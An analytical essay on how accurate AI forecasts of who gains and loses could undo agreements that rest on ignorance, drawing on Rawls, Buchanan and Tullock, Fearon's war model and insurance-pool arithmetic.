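# AI Forecasting, the Veil of Ignorance and the Loss of Consensus

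## The worry, and the idea of a veil of ignorance

People often accept a common rule before they know how it will treat them. Citizens adopt a constitution without knowing which party will govern in thirty years, and workers pay into a sickness fund without knowing who will fall ill. They may agree partly because of this ignorance. AI systems may come to supply accurate distributional forecasts, which are predictions of who will gain or lose from a policy, an event or a technology, and by how much. The worry is that people who learn they will come out ahead will refuse an agreement they would have signed in ignorance.

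Suppose a town of 100 households sits on a river. Engineers expect one bad flood in the next ten years. They think it will wreck ten houses, at a cost of 200,000 dollars each, but they don't know which ten. The households plan a risk pool, a group whose members share the cost of losses that fall on some of them. Each will pay 20,000 dollars, and the pool will rebuild whatever the flood destroys. Each household has a one-in-ten chance of losing 200,000 dollars, so its expected loss is 20,000 dollars. All 100 households therefore have the same reason to sign: by paying their expected loss, they get rid of a risk that could ruin them.

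Now suppose that a week before the signing someone runs an accurate model of the river and publishes a list of the ten houses. For ninety households the pool has become a bill of 20,000 dollars with nothing in return. For the other ten it is worth 180,000 dollars each. The flood is no bigger than before and the town is no poorer. But a vote that would have gone 100 to 0 in favour now goes 90 to 10 against, if people vote with their wallets. (The list also does some good, since the ten families can at least move out in time.)

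### Choosing without knowing who one is

Philosophers and economists studied agreement under ignorance long before the current worry about AI, mostly through thought experiments. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for the main institutions of their society if none of them knew their own place in it. He called this setting the original position, and the restriction on knowledge the veil of ignorance. Behind the veil, people don't know their class, their talents, their idea of a good life, how much they dislike risk, which generation they belong to, or how rich their society is.

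The veil of ignorance removes any basis for bargaining. Rawls points out that someone who threatened to hold out for principles that favour him could not tell which principles those were. For the same reason, coalitions cannot form. And since everyone has the same information and reasons equally well, they are all convinced by the same arguments, so one person picked at random could choose for everybody.

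Rawls thought people behind the veil would choose two principles. The first gives everyone equal basic rights and liberties. The second allows inequalities of wealth and authority only if they benefit everyone, especially the least advantaged. Philosophers call the economic part of the second principle the difference principle.

Rawls illustrates bargaining without a veil using an example from the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Matthew plays the trumpet, Luke plays the piano, and they have to divide up the evenings. Matthew would rather they both played at once than neither did, while Luke would prefer silence. Matthew is therefore in a stronger position to make threats, and Braithwaite's solution gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls objects that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. The ninety households on dry ground have an even stronger bargaining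 position than Matthew, because they lose nothing by walking away.

Rawls himself points out one gap in the construction. His parties know that they are all alive at the same time, and this alone would let them favour their own generation by refusing to save anything for later ones. He has to add further assumptions to stop them. It seems that one piece of knowledge about their position can make people partial, even if they know nothing else about themselves.

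The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar restriction earlier, in papers of 1953 and 1955, and arrived at a different rule. His chooser knows a great deal, including everyone's desires and the particular facts of their society. He does not know which of these people he is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* calls this a "thin" veil and Rawls's a "thick" one. If the chooser gives himself an equal chance of turning out to be any of $n$ people, and a rule would give them utilities $u_1, \dots, u_n$, then his expected utility under that rule is

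$$\frac{u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_n}{n}$$

which is simply the average. A rational chooser in that position picks the rule with the highest average utility.

The two rules can easily conflict. Suppose two economic systems each have three groups of equal size, and each group's utility equals its income. The first system gives the groups 9, 10 and 11, and the second gives them 4, 15 and 20. Harsanyi's chooser takes the second because its average is 13 rather than 10. The difference principle favours the first because its worst-off group has 9 rather than 4. Rawls argues that nobody who sees himself as an equal would accept a lasting loss merely so that others could gain more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the objection that the thin veil takes people's desires as they are, including any racial prejudice that an unjust society has produced in them. Other critics, including Amartya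 Sen, doubt that Rawls's parties would settle on any one answer. So even if ignorance of their own identities removes people's motive to bargain, what they agree on also depends on what else they know and how they treat risk.

### Real uncertainty about lasting rules

In *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962) asked how a self-interested person would choose the rules by which a group will later make decisions, such as how large a majority a vote should need. They assumed that the people choosing the rules know who they are but do not know the future.

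In the book's sixth chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, this person weighs the harm he expects from other people's decisions against the time and haggling it takes to reach a decision. The expected harm, $C$, falls as the number of people who must agree, $N_a$, rises, and it reaches zero at unanimity because he can then veto whatever hurts him. The time and haggling, $D$, climb steeply near unanimity because every voter can hold out. He prefers the rule that minimizes $C(N_a) + D(N_a)$.

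He need not be generous to favour rules that suit people in general. He cannot predict whether he will win or lose on any given issue, so he assumes he will sometimes do each. Buchanan and Tullock compare him to a player who discusses the rules of a game before play begins. Players may disagree about how a rule would work in practice, but discussion can narrow this difference of opinion.

They also worked out what it would take for someone to back a partisan rule. He would have to foresee which issues would come up, and how some of them would turn out under the best general rule. A rival rule would have to serve him better on those issues, and his gains from it would have to outweigh his losses on everything else. Everyone would also have to agree to it. Buchanan and Tullock thought that people might often meet the earlier conditions, but relied on the last two to prevent partisan rules,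 because weighing the gains against the losses would take near omniscience and the people whom the rule would hurt would refuse to agree.

Accurate forecasting directly affects the weighing, because someone with good enough forecasts needs less omniscience of his own. General agreement is still needed however accurate the forecasts are, but that requirement only protects people against a rule that someone has rigged. It can't make a person who foresees his own losses agree to an even-handed rule, so the group may end up with no rule at all.

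The chapter concedes that its analysis has "little relevance" for a society sharply divided by class, race or religion, where people can predict the coalitions and one already dominates. If its motives were purely economic, the dominant group would never give the others an equal part in government. Buchanan and Tullock cautioned against making too much of this, because coalitions tend not to last where people can move between groups. Still, they had identified predictability as what breaks the agreement, though in their case the predictability came from a rigid social order.

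In 1985 Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan wrote of a "veil of uncertainty", meaning people's real ignorance of how a lasting rule will affect them. The more cases a rule covers and the longer it will stay in force, the harder it is for any one person to work out how it will affect him. In their example, a dairy farmer will fight a cut in the support price for milk because he can see what it would cost him. But he might back a general rule against political interference with any price, because he cannot easily tell whether it would make him richer or poorer. Brennan and Buchanan granted that this veil is usually partial and matches Rawls's only in the limiting case, but they saw an advantage in letting people choose without having to pretend that they do not know who they are.

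### What a forecast can lift

Information acts on these veils in quite different ways, and the whole question about AI depends on the difference.

Rawls's veil restricts which reasons count. Anyone can go behind it at any time by arguing only from what it permits, and Rawls wanted the information there to be "at all times the same". However much data she has, a householder who has read the list of ten houses can still ask what she would think fair if she had not read it. Better data might even help, because Rawls puts no limit on general facts. His parties know economics, psychology and whatever other general laws bear on their choice. They may use the fact that one house in ten on such a river will flood, but not the fact that a particular house is theirs and will flood. If an AI system discovered that a certain gene causes a certain illness, the parties would know this too, but not whether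 they carried the gene. Rawls added that, other things equal, principles of justice should rest on simple facts that everyone can follow, so he might have been wary of an argument for a principle if only a very large model could check that argument.

The veil of uncertainty, by contrast, depends on what people actually know. It lasts until they learn how they will fare. Someone who enters an address into the river model lifts the veil for that address, and nobody can restore it by deciding to reason differently.

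Rawls's device does not settle how people will act. The householder may conclude behind the veil that sharing the losses is fair, and then vote against it to save 20,000 dollars. So accurate forecasts are no objection to Rawls's theory of justice, which never relied on anyone's actual ignorance. They are a problem for people who expect a real insurance pool, constitution or treaty to win support because its members cannot tell how they will do under it. (Whether consent of that sort deserves any moral weight is a separate matter.)

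### The argument in four premises

Stated in full, the worry is an argument with four premises:

1. Some present agreement depends on people not knowing who will gain.
2. AI will reveal who gains precisely enough, and early enough, to matter.
3. People who learn their position will follow their interest.
4. Bargaining will not restore agreement on comparable terms.

Where all four hold, the agreement fails, or gives way to one that favours whoever turned out to be well placed.

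The flood town was designed to meet all four, but small changes would make any one of them false. Perhaps the neighbours would have shared the losses anyway, out of friendship or because the law obliges them to, in which case the pool never depended on ignorance. Or perhaps the model is less precise, and can only separate the houses into twenty with a 14 per cent chance of flooding and eighty with a 9 per cent chance. A household at 9 per cent has an expected loss of 18,000 dollars. The pool charges it 2,000 dollars more than that, which many people would pay for safety. Enough of the ninety safe households might also vote for the pool even though they know they will never draw on it.

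Bargaining is hopeless in the original example because the ten would have nothing left after compensating the ninety. To win them back, the ten would have to pay each of them 20,000 dollars, or 1.8 million dollars in all, which is exactly what the ten stand to gain. But if a flood wall cost less than the damage it prevented, the ten could pay for it, or pay others to help build it, and still be better off.

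The conclusion needs all four premises, so modest doubts about each add up. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of holding for a given agreement, and the premises are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 41 per cent.

Several writers have made versions of this argument. The political scientists Torben Iversen and Philipp Rehm argue that data about people's health and habits are lifting the veil from social insurance, and that people at low risk will grow less willing to share a pool with everyone else. The philosopher Lisa Herzog takes up the argument but adds that the same data may also make people more willing to share, by showing them how little they did to earn their low risk. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reach a related conclusion about advanced AI in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect AI that can do the work of human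 researchers to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. They hold that agreements to share power after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. They emphasize how slowly human institutions move, which would be a reason to start early even if everyone already knew who would win.

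## What an agreement can rest on

The argument's first premise is that some present agreement depends on people not knowing who will gain. The flood town's pool depended on this ignorance, but people sign agreements for many reasons. An accurate forecast affects those reasons differently, and sometimes it even settles a quarrel. How much we should worry therefore depends on how many real agreements resemble the pool.

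### Not knowing who will gain

The households in the flood town agree on the odds, and the only thing they don't know is whose houses will be destroyed. Their pool can break up only if they learn that some households face more risk than others. A more accurate estimate of the odds they share would not hurt it. If the engineers raised their estimate of everyone's risk from 10 to 12 per cent, each household would pay 24,000 dollars instead of 20,000 and would still have the same reason to sign.

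People may not know how an agreement will affect them, yet the agreement may not depend on their ignorance. No driver knows which collisions he will avoid because everyone keeps to the same side of the road. If he were given the full list in advance, he would still want the rule, since he gains nothing from a road on which people choose their own side. An agreement rests on the veil of uncertainty only if everyone gains in expectation and someone actually loses. The pool meets this condition because ninety of its members end up losing.

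### When both sides expect to win

People may also agree because each of them is confident, and they cannot all be right. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn, although either can back down. Each man values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. If he thinks he will win with probability $p$, his expected value from fighting is

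$$p - 5(1-p) = 6p - 5$$

This is positive only if $p$ is more than five-sixths, or about 83 per cent. In the example, each man puts his own chance at 85 per cent or more.

Suppose both men read an accurate forecast that gives the first a 60 per cent chance of winning. His expected value is −1.4 and his opponent's is −2.6, so neither wants to fight. Other odds would change the two values, but they would still add up to −4. Under any shared forecast, then, at least one man will want to go home, even if the winner remains uncertain. The duel depends on the men disagreeing about the odds, whereas people in the flood town could know the odds and still sign.

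Economists call this spurious unanimity, meaning agreement on an action among people who hold incompatible beliefs about its results. The term comes from *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015), an essay that the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin wrote in 1997 and published much later. Mongin imagines a poor country with old crafts and gentle farming, across a river from a rich and fast-growing neighbour. An international organization will pay for a bridge if the people of the poor country agree, and they all do. One group wants the bridge because it expects an influx of foreign goods and techniques to end a way of life it considers backward. The rest love that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect only a little extra traffic and convenience.

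Mongin attacked the Pareto principle, the rule in welfare economics that society should prefer whatever all its members prefer. He argued that the organization should give this unanimity no weight because the reasons behind it conflict. He did not conclude that the bridge was a bad idea, and Gilboa and colleagues are just as careful about the duel. They propose that society has to follow a unanimous preference only where everyone agrees on the odds.

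A forecast that breaks up a spurious agreement is hard to regret, because without it, whichever group was wrong about the bridge would have voted for something it hated.

### Two ideals and one AI policy

The same thing can happen with a policy on AI. Suppose a country is considering a large public programme to use AI systems for medical research, and two groups support it. The conservers want people to live long, healthy lives and otherwise stay much as they are. The transformers want people to redesign their bodies and minds, and see curing disease as a first step. Each group values a future that follows its own ideal at 100, one that follows the other group's at 0, and going without the programme at 40. The conservers think there is a 20 per cent chance that the programme will lead to the transformers' future. The transformers put that chance at 70 per cent.

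| Chance that the programme leads to transformation | Value to conservers | Value to transformers | Who backs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's own estimate (20% and 70%) | 80 | 70 | Both |
| Shared forecast of 50% | 50 | 50 | Both |
| Shared forecast of 90% | 10 | 90 | Transformers only |

At first each group supports the programme because it expects its own side to win. After a shared forecast of 50 per cent, both still support it, but now because, as in the flood town, neither can tell whose future it will bring. This holds for any shared forecast between 40 and 60 per cent. If the forecast is 90 per cent, the conservers find that they have been helping to build a future they consider worthless, and they leave.

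The result depends on how bad the alternative is. If going without the programme were worth 60 to each group instead of 40, the transformers would need a forecast above 60 per cent and the conservers one below 40. No shared forecast could satisfy both, so their original agreement would have depended on their forecasts differing, as in the duel. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose a test that the programme passes when the alternative is worth 40 but fails when it is worth 60. The test requires unanimous support and at least one belief that, if everyone held it, would give each person a reason to agree.

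So an agreement can be partly spurious. The conservers' 80 and the transformers' 70 were inflated, and a forecast of 50 per cent corrects both while the country keeps the programme. A sharper forecast then takes away something valuable, because while both groups were ignorant, they could expect 50 rather than 40.

### Conflicts of interest and conflicts of values

The householders have a conflict of interest. They may agree about what would be best for the town, but each would like to pay less of the cost. The conservers and transformers have a conflict of values, because they disagree about which future is better, even for people they will never meet. One way to tell the two kinds of conflict apart is to imagine the parties changing places. If a family on dry ground swapped houses with a family on the list, they would also swap sides, whereas a conserver and a transformer could swap houses,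 jobs and bank accounts and still disagree.

A forecast can reveal a conflict over interests or over values, and bargaining works differently for each. People whose interests conflict can often settle with a transfer, in which those who gain from an agreement pay those who lose to keep them in it. Money is less useful when values conflict. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, notes that offering people cash to give up a sacred value seems to make them less willing to compromise, although they are more open to exchanging it for another sacred value.

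People with different values often care most about different things, so they can trade. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end suffering in the wild even if most habitats disappear. They are racing to control the first AGI, and the winner will impose its values. Each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each expects 50 from the race. But the ecologists may care more about the variety of species and about large animals than about the number of termites. The welfarists could reduce the suffering of the animals that the ecologists would miss least, while keeping some of everything. Tomasik guesses that such a deal might be worth 60 to each side.

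If a forecast then gives the ecologists a 90 per cent chance of winning, they expect 90 from the race and will no longer accept 60. The two sides could still apply the compromise to a fifth of all habitats and leave the rest to the ecologists. If value is proportional to area, the ecologists get 92 and the welfarists 12, compared with 90 and 10 from racing on. Both sides still gain by signing, but the welfarists now get 12 instead of 60. Tomasik accepts that compromises depend on power in this way, whatever people's intuitions about fairness. The two sides can still agree, but on terms that are far from comparable, so the fourth premise of the argument holds even when both sides sign.

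(Some parties would rather gamble than compromise at any odds near even. If a group thinks that twice the resources are worth four times as much, half of everything is worth a quarter of the whole to it, while an even chance of winning everything is worth half.)

### Agreeing on the action without agreeing on the reasons

Many laws have supporters who could never agree on why the law is right. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such a law the product of an incompletely theorized agreement. In the form that interests him most, people agree on a particular result and a modest reason for it, without taking up fundamental principles. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein 1994) gives the example of protecting endangered species. Some people support it because they think we have obligations to nature itself, others because they want stable ecosystems, and others because they hope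 an obscure species will one day yield a medicine.

He thinks courts largely work like this, because judges have many cases and little time, and have to keep working with colleagues whose deepest beliefs they don't share. The lecture opens with a remark by Stephen Breyer, who explained that the US Sentencing Commission had relied on past practice instead of working out a rational scale of punishments because it found good arguments for opposing positions.

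A forecast of winners and losers should do little damage to an agreement like the one on endangered species, because its supporters weren't counting on a personal gain. A forecast of the agreement's results could still lead some of them to withdraw. If a model shows that a certain beetle will never yield a drug, supporters who hoped for medicines will lose interest in that beetle. Those who believe in obligations to nature will not, and those who worry about ecosystems will want to know which animals eat it. Because the coalition loses members one at a time, each for a different reason, it may last a long time.

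Sunstein also describes agreements in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it means in particular cases. Legislators have created large regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules must be "feasible" or leave "a margin of safety" and letting others work out the details. Constitution-makers in Eastern Europe adopted abstract provisions whose meaning people later disputed sharply. These agreements look much more vulnerable to forecasting. If every legislator could ask a model which factories a "feasible" standard would close, and how courts would read the word over the next twenty years, the word would no longer hide their disagreement. Vagueness makes it hard for people to see how a rule will affect them, much as Brennan and Buchanan thought generality and permanence did.

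Mongin was less impressed by agreement that people reach for different reasons, even when nobody is uncertain about anything. In another version of his bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will both destroy the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The cynics, as he calls them, want the tradition gone but would rather the poor stayed poor, since better-off people might demand a say in politics. The sentimentalists want the poor to be more comfortable but regret losing the tradition. Each group thinks the effect it wants outweighs the one it dislikes, so both support the bridge. No forecast could divide them, because they already know what the bridge will do. Mongin still denied that their unanimity gives an outside observer a reason to support the bridge, since the observer would have to decide which group was right. Someone who shares Sunstein's outlook could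 accept this and still be glad that the two groups have found something they can do together.

### Goods that serve almost any aim

People with very different views of life agree that health, wealth and autonomy are worth having. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this agreement to break down as technology advances, mainly because it rests on these goods being useful for so many purposes. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasant experience is good for a person, wants people to be healthy. So does someone who thinks people's lives go well when they get what they want. Neither values health for its own sake, and they agree on it because poor health currently gets in the way of both aims.

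With much more powerful technology, they could pursue those aims directly. The hedonist's ideal life might come to resemble undifferentiated bliss, in which a person hardly wants anything. The other theorist would see this as a poor life, perhaps worse than the lives people have now. MacAskill and Moorhouse picture two groups working down lists of improvements in order of priority. Both lists start with ending easily curable diseases and extreme poverty. Eventually the groups run out of shared items, and pursuing one group's best future would rule out the other's.

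They also suspect that present agreement is shallower than it looks, since people have good reasons to conform. Their example is the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more. Similarly, two walkers who set off from the same spot must be close together after ten metres whichever way they go, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles.

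In this argument, the power to pursue each aim fully ends the agreement. A forecast only shows the coming disagreement earlier. That need not matter much, because two groups who know they will disagree about the design of minds in 2090 can still cure malaria together. It matters if an early step helps decide who will control the later ones, as the medical programme did for the conservers and transformers. Then the group that expects to lose out later has a reason to object straight away.

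The argument also concerns a very demanding kind of agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people would converge closely enough to secure most of the value the future could hold, and they think even two utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best. They place more hope in bargaining, and suggest that people with common-sense values might take the Milky Way while total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, take the other galaxies. Ordinary politics needs much less agreement, so their prediction gives little reason to expect that agreement on hospitals and clean water will soon collapse. It is better evidence that we can infer little from such agreement about what people will want once they have plenty of both.

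### Wanting the same thing

Some agreements rest on a shared interest or a shared value. If one wall protected every house in the flood town, a better model of the river might change how high the town built the wall, but it would give nobody a reason to leave the agreement. Neighbours who share the losses on principle would also stay in the agreement after seeing the list of ten houses.

New information can lead people who agree to change their minds and still agree. Mongin illustrates this with an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, then tell an observer whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Both drew white. Each thinks the other probably drew black, which would make the total one, so both answer "odd". The observer can infer that both drew white, because anyone who had drawn black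 would have answered "even". The total is therefore two, and both answers are wrong. If the two people heard each other's answers, they would both switch to "even".

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a similar objection to the rule that society should follow unanimous preferences when everyone agrees on the odds. The rule can endorse a preference that everyone would abandon if they pooled their private information. For people with a common aim, then, a forecast can correct a mistake they all share.

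### Forecasts that create agreement

If forecasts can correct a belief that people share, they can also reconcile people who disagree, which is the best argument against the worry as a whole. Forethought points out that much apparent moral disagreement is really about facts. Similarly, Gilboa and colleagues write that everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people have very different views about how to achieve them. Two people may disagree about euthanasia only because they expect different consequences from legalizing it. An accurate forecast that both trust should then settle their disagreement.

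War provides the clearest model. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asks why two rational states would fight when both could avoid the losses of war by agreeing in advance on the likely result. He compares them to two people dividing 100 dollars, either of whom can start a fight. A fight costs each of them 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is therefore worth 30 dollars to each on average, and both do better with any split that gives each more than 30.

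In general, suppose that A would win a war with probability $p$, and that the war would cost the two sides $c_A$ and $c_B$ as fractions of the prize. A expects $p - c_A$ from fighting, so it will accept any larger share. B expects $1 - p - c_B$, so it will let A have anything less than $p + c_B$. Both sides prefer peace if A's share lies between

$$p - c_A \quad \text{and} \quad p + c_B$$

This is the bargaining range, and its width is $c_A + c_B$, the total cost of the war. As long as the prize is divisible and neither side likes gambling for its own sake, there is always some deal that both prefer to fighting.

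If both sides are optimistic about winning, they can miss that deal. Suppose A thinks it would win a war with probability 0.7, B thinks A would win with probability 0.4, and each would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. A then demands at least 0.6 of the prize, but B will concede at most 0.5, so they fight. If both come to accept a forecast that A would win with probability 0.55, A will settle for anything above 0.45 and B will concede anything below 0.65, so both would accept an even split.

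As in the duel, a forecast that ends an agreement to fight also makes a peaceful agreement possible. The forecast doesn't have to be right. If both sides accept the same number, the range of settlements they both prefer to war is as wide as the war's total cost. They could still disagree somewhat, as long as their estimates differed by less than 0.2.

A very confident forecast does not eliminate the bargaining range either. If both sides accept that A would win with probability 0.95, A demands at least 85 per cent of the prize, and B is better off conceding that much than fighting. B keeps at most 15 per cent, but a deal is still possible. Avoiding a war saves resources however much the parties know, whereas the flood town had no deal available once the list had removed the risk.

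Fearon did not think that information alone would prevent wars. He writes that estimates may conflict because leaders believe their own nationalist rhetoric or because analysts read the same complicated facts differently, and an impartial forecast might help with both. But a state may also know something its rival doesn't and have a reason to hide it. Before the war of 1904, Japan had better intelligence than Russia about Russian forces in the region, and it knew the quality of its own largely untested army. Russia thought itself much stronger and would not make real concessions. According to Fearon, Japan could not correct this mistake because the Russians had no reason to believe its claims, and explaining how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan. A forecasting system would have faced the same difficulty unless both governments gave it their secrets and trusted its forecasts.

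An accurate forecast can cause a war. In a simplified version of Fearon's account of preventive war, A and B dispute a prize that yields 1 a year for ten years, and war would subtract 1 in total from each side's payoff. B would win a war this year with probability 0.7, so attacking now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to B. Both sides have read the same forecast that B's chance will be only 0.2 from next year. A will then be able to push B down to what B could get by fighting, which is 0.2 × 9 − 1 = 0.8. Even if A gives B all of this year's prize, B gets only 1.8 by waiting, so B attacks. Both would have done better with a guaranteed 65–35 split in B's favour for all ten years, but no one can hold A to it once A is stronger.

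Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over things the parties cannot divide are commitment problems too, which somewhat reduces what better information can fix. *War Is in the Error Term*, another reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, so whether a particular war breaks out is partly a matter of chance.

The argument that forecasts can help resolve disputes is therefore strong where people misjudge a fact that matters to all of them, such as the odds of a war or the effects of a law. It does not apply to the flood town, where nobody had misjudged anything.

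### Telling the grounds apart

The same wording can rest on any of these grounds, so readers can't tell from the text which one an agreement has. They can find out by asking the parties a few questions.

| Ground | What to ask the parties | The answer that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Veil of uncertainty | Would you still sign if you knew that you would be one of those who lose? | No, although everyone accepts the same odds |
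| Spurious unanimity | How likely is each result? | Their odds conflict, and no single set of odds would lead them all to sign |
| Goods that serve many aims | What would you do with this once everyone had plenty? | They give different uses, and the uses get in each other's way |
| Agreement without shared reasons | What discovery would change your mind? | Each party names a different one |
| Shared values or interests | What discovery would change your mind? | They all name the same one, and it has nothing to do with who they are |

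The best place to start is the odds people give themselves of coming out ahead, because someone who is sure he will win a duel won't think hard about losing it. People may also hide their reasons for agreeing, or not know them. Asking them to bet on their stated odds would give some idea of whether they believe those odds. A better check is to see who stays in the agreement when information about the outcome arrives.

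People can support the same agreement for different reasons, so its survival in practice often depends on how many still have a reason to support it. The ten listed households in the flood town will vote for the pool whatever happens. The pool keeps its majority if 41 of the other ninety have some reason to support it besides not knowing.

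## How a forecast can split people who agreed

The list of ten houses left the other ninety households in the flood town with no risk. Most forecasts are less sharp and leave everyone with some risk, so whether people stay in a pool depends on how much they would pay for safety. We can calculate this with a small model.

### One pool, before and after

Suppose everyone in a large group has wealth of 100 and may lose 64 of it. A person's utility is the square root of her wealth, so it falls from 10 to 6 if she suffers the loss. Square roots rise more and more slowly, which means that she prefers a certain sum to a gamble with the same average. If her chance of loss is $p$ and she stands alone, her expected utility is

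$$10(1-p) + 6p = 10 - 4p$$

At a shared risk of 25 per cent, this comes to 9.0. If the group forms a pool, each member pays the average loss of 16 and keeps 84 for certain. That gives her a utility of $\sqrt{84}$, or about 9.165, so everyone joins. They would pay up to 19 for the same cover, because keeping 81 for certain still gives a utility of 9.0.

A forecast then shows that half the members face a risk of 5 per cent and half a risk of 45 per cent. The average is still 25 per cent, so the forecast doesn't change how much the group will lose. But a low-risk member gets 9.8 alone, more than the 9.165 she gets in the pool, so she leaves. Each high-risk member would get 8.2 alone, or 8.44 by paying 28.8 into a pool with the others at high risk.

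*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) borrows a distinction between chance solidarity, in which people who face similar risks share the cost of bad luck, and risk solidarity, in which low-risk people subsidize high-risk people. People who dislike risk enough will join the first kind without being generous. After the forecast, the low-risk half see the same contract as the second kind, because a low-risk member who stayed would pay 16 for cover that costs 3.2 to provide, giving away 12.8.

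The forecast also makes the pool harder to sustain. Before the forecast, the pool only had to attract a person of average risk. Afterwards, it has to attract people with a 5 per cent risk and people with a 45 per cent risk separately, and a large benefit to the second group can't make up for a loss to the first. *Relational Communication* (2019) finds the same problem in long-running relationships, where public information stops the parties from averaging their incentives to cooperate across different circumstances.

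### Why everyone would have voted against publication

Before the forecast, each member has an even chance of turning out to be low-risk or high-risk. If someone publishes it, she can expect 9.12, the average of 9.8 and 8.44, compared with 9.165 if no one does. So every member would vote against publication, including those who will turn out to be low-risk, and would give up about 0.84 units of wealth to prevent it. The pool protects each member against the loss but not against learning that she is high-risk.

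Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, the harm done when public information arrives before people have insured each other against what it reveals. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) describes people who own claims to corn that pay out in different states of the world, such as good and bad weather. They want to trade these claims so that nobody depends too heavily on one state. If someone announces the true state before they trade, claims on the other state become worthless and their owners have nothing to trade. Hirshleifer concluded that a community of risk-averse people would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had traded.

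This conflicts with the statistician David Blackwell's result that a decision-maker is never worse off with more information. *The Value of Information* explains that this result can fail when a signal changes what people can do. After the forecast, nobody in the pool can buy full cover for 16 any more. *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements* (Schlee 2001) proves that in competitive markets, better information makes every real person worse off if total demand matches that of one imaginary person who owns all the economy's wealth. The imaginary owner is indifferent to the information, so an analyst who looked only at totals would miss the harm.

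The harm in the model is fairly small, though. If the low-risk half also form a pool, they get 9.84 each, and the loss from publication falls from 0.84 to 0.49. A useful warning could easily be worth more than that. Suppose the high-risk half can use the forecast to reduce their risk from 45 to 43.5 per cent at no cost, perhaps by moving their valuables upstairs. Then everyone would vote in advance to publish it. Eckwert and Zilcha (2003), in *Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information*, call this benefit from better decisions the Blackwell effect and contrast it with the Hirshleifer effect. *The Two Faces of Information* makes a similar contrast between the help public information gives people in protecting themselves and the damage it does to the insurance market.

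The low-risk half would still leave the common pool after such a forecast. So a forecast can end an agreement even if everyone, before learning their own risk, would expect to be better off with the forecast. It's therefore a mistake to measure the harm of forecasting by counting the agreements it breaks up.

The vote against publication also depends on members judging their own risk realistically. Suppose each member thinks she has a 57 per cent chance of being low-risk, although only half of them are. She then puts her risk at about 22 per cent and still prefers the pool to standing alone. But she expects 9.21 from publication, so the whole group votes for the forecast that will break up its pool. Hirshleifer's example is horse racing. A race may cost 100 dollars to run and produce information worth 5 dollars to society, but several owners who each expect to win 90 dollars will jointly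 fund it.

### How sharp the forecast has to be

A person whose only alternative is to stand alone stays in the pool as long as $10 - 4p$ is less than 9.165, which means her risk is above about 20.9 per cent. A forecast that divides the group into people at 22 per cent and people at 28 per cent therefore leaves the pool intact, as a less precise river model might have done in the flood town.

A much weaker forecast is enough to split the members if those at low risk can form their own pool. At a risk of 24 per cent, they would each pay 15.36 instead of 16. Any forecast that gives members different risks therefore ends their agreement, provided that low-risk members can prove their risk and a new pool costs nothing to run. If running it costs 1 per member, they will leave only if their risk is below about 23.4 per cent.

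| Forecast | Low-risk members stay if the alternative is standing alone? | Low-risk members stay if they can form their own pool? | Cost of publication to each member if both groups form pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 24%, half at 26% | Yes | No | 0.001 |
| Half at 15%, half at 35% | No | No | 0.12 |
| Half at 5%, half at 45% | No | No | 0.49 |
| Three-quarters at 0%, one-quarter at 100% | No | No | 3 |

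The last column shows how much wealth each member would give up beforehand to stop publication. The amount rises slowly at first because people sorted into slightly different pools are still almost fully insured at almost the same price. A perfect forecast leaves no uncertainty to insure, so it eliminates the whole benefit of pooling, which was the difference between 84 and 81. Most of the harm from better prediction therefore occurs as forecasts become nearly perfect and risks turn into known losses.

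The pool might keep its low-risk members by charging them less. A person at 5 per cent whose only alternative is to bear the risk alone will pay up to 3.96 for cover, so the pool could charge her that and charge the high-risk half 28.04 each instead of 16. Nobody would leave and everyone would still be fully insured. *Credit Access and Mutual Risk Sharing* (2025) studies a mutual fund for borrowers that has to bargain in this way. It can ask a member with a good offer elsewhere to contribute no more than she would lose by leaving. Once outside offers are good enough, improving access to them lowers members' welfare, as judged in advance, even though the same people stay enrolled and fully insured, so an observer who looked only for departures would miss the change.

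### When a majority can bind the rest

So far, anyone could leave the pool. If the law makes everyone join and a majority can repeal it, the pool's survival depends on how many people a forecast puts on each side. In the original example, the two halves tie. Suppose instead that 60 per cent of people face a risk of 5 per cent and the rest a risk of 55 per cent. The average is still 25 per cent, but a majority will vote to abolish the pool. If 40 per cent face a risk of 5 per cent and 60 per cent face a risk of about 38 per cent, the average is the same but the pool survives.

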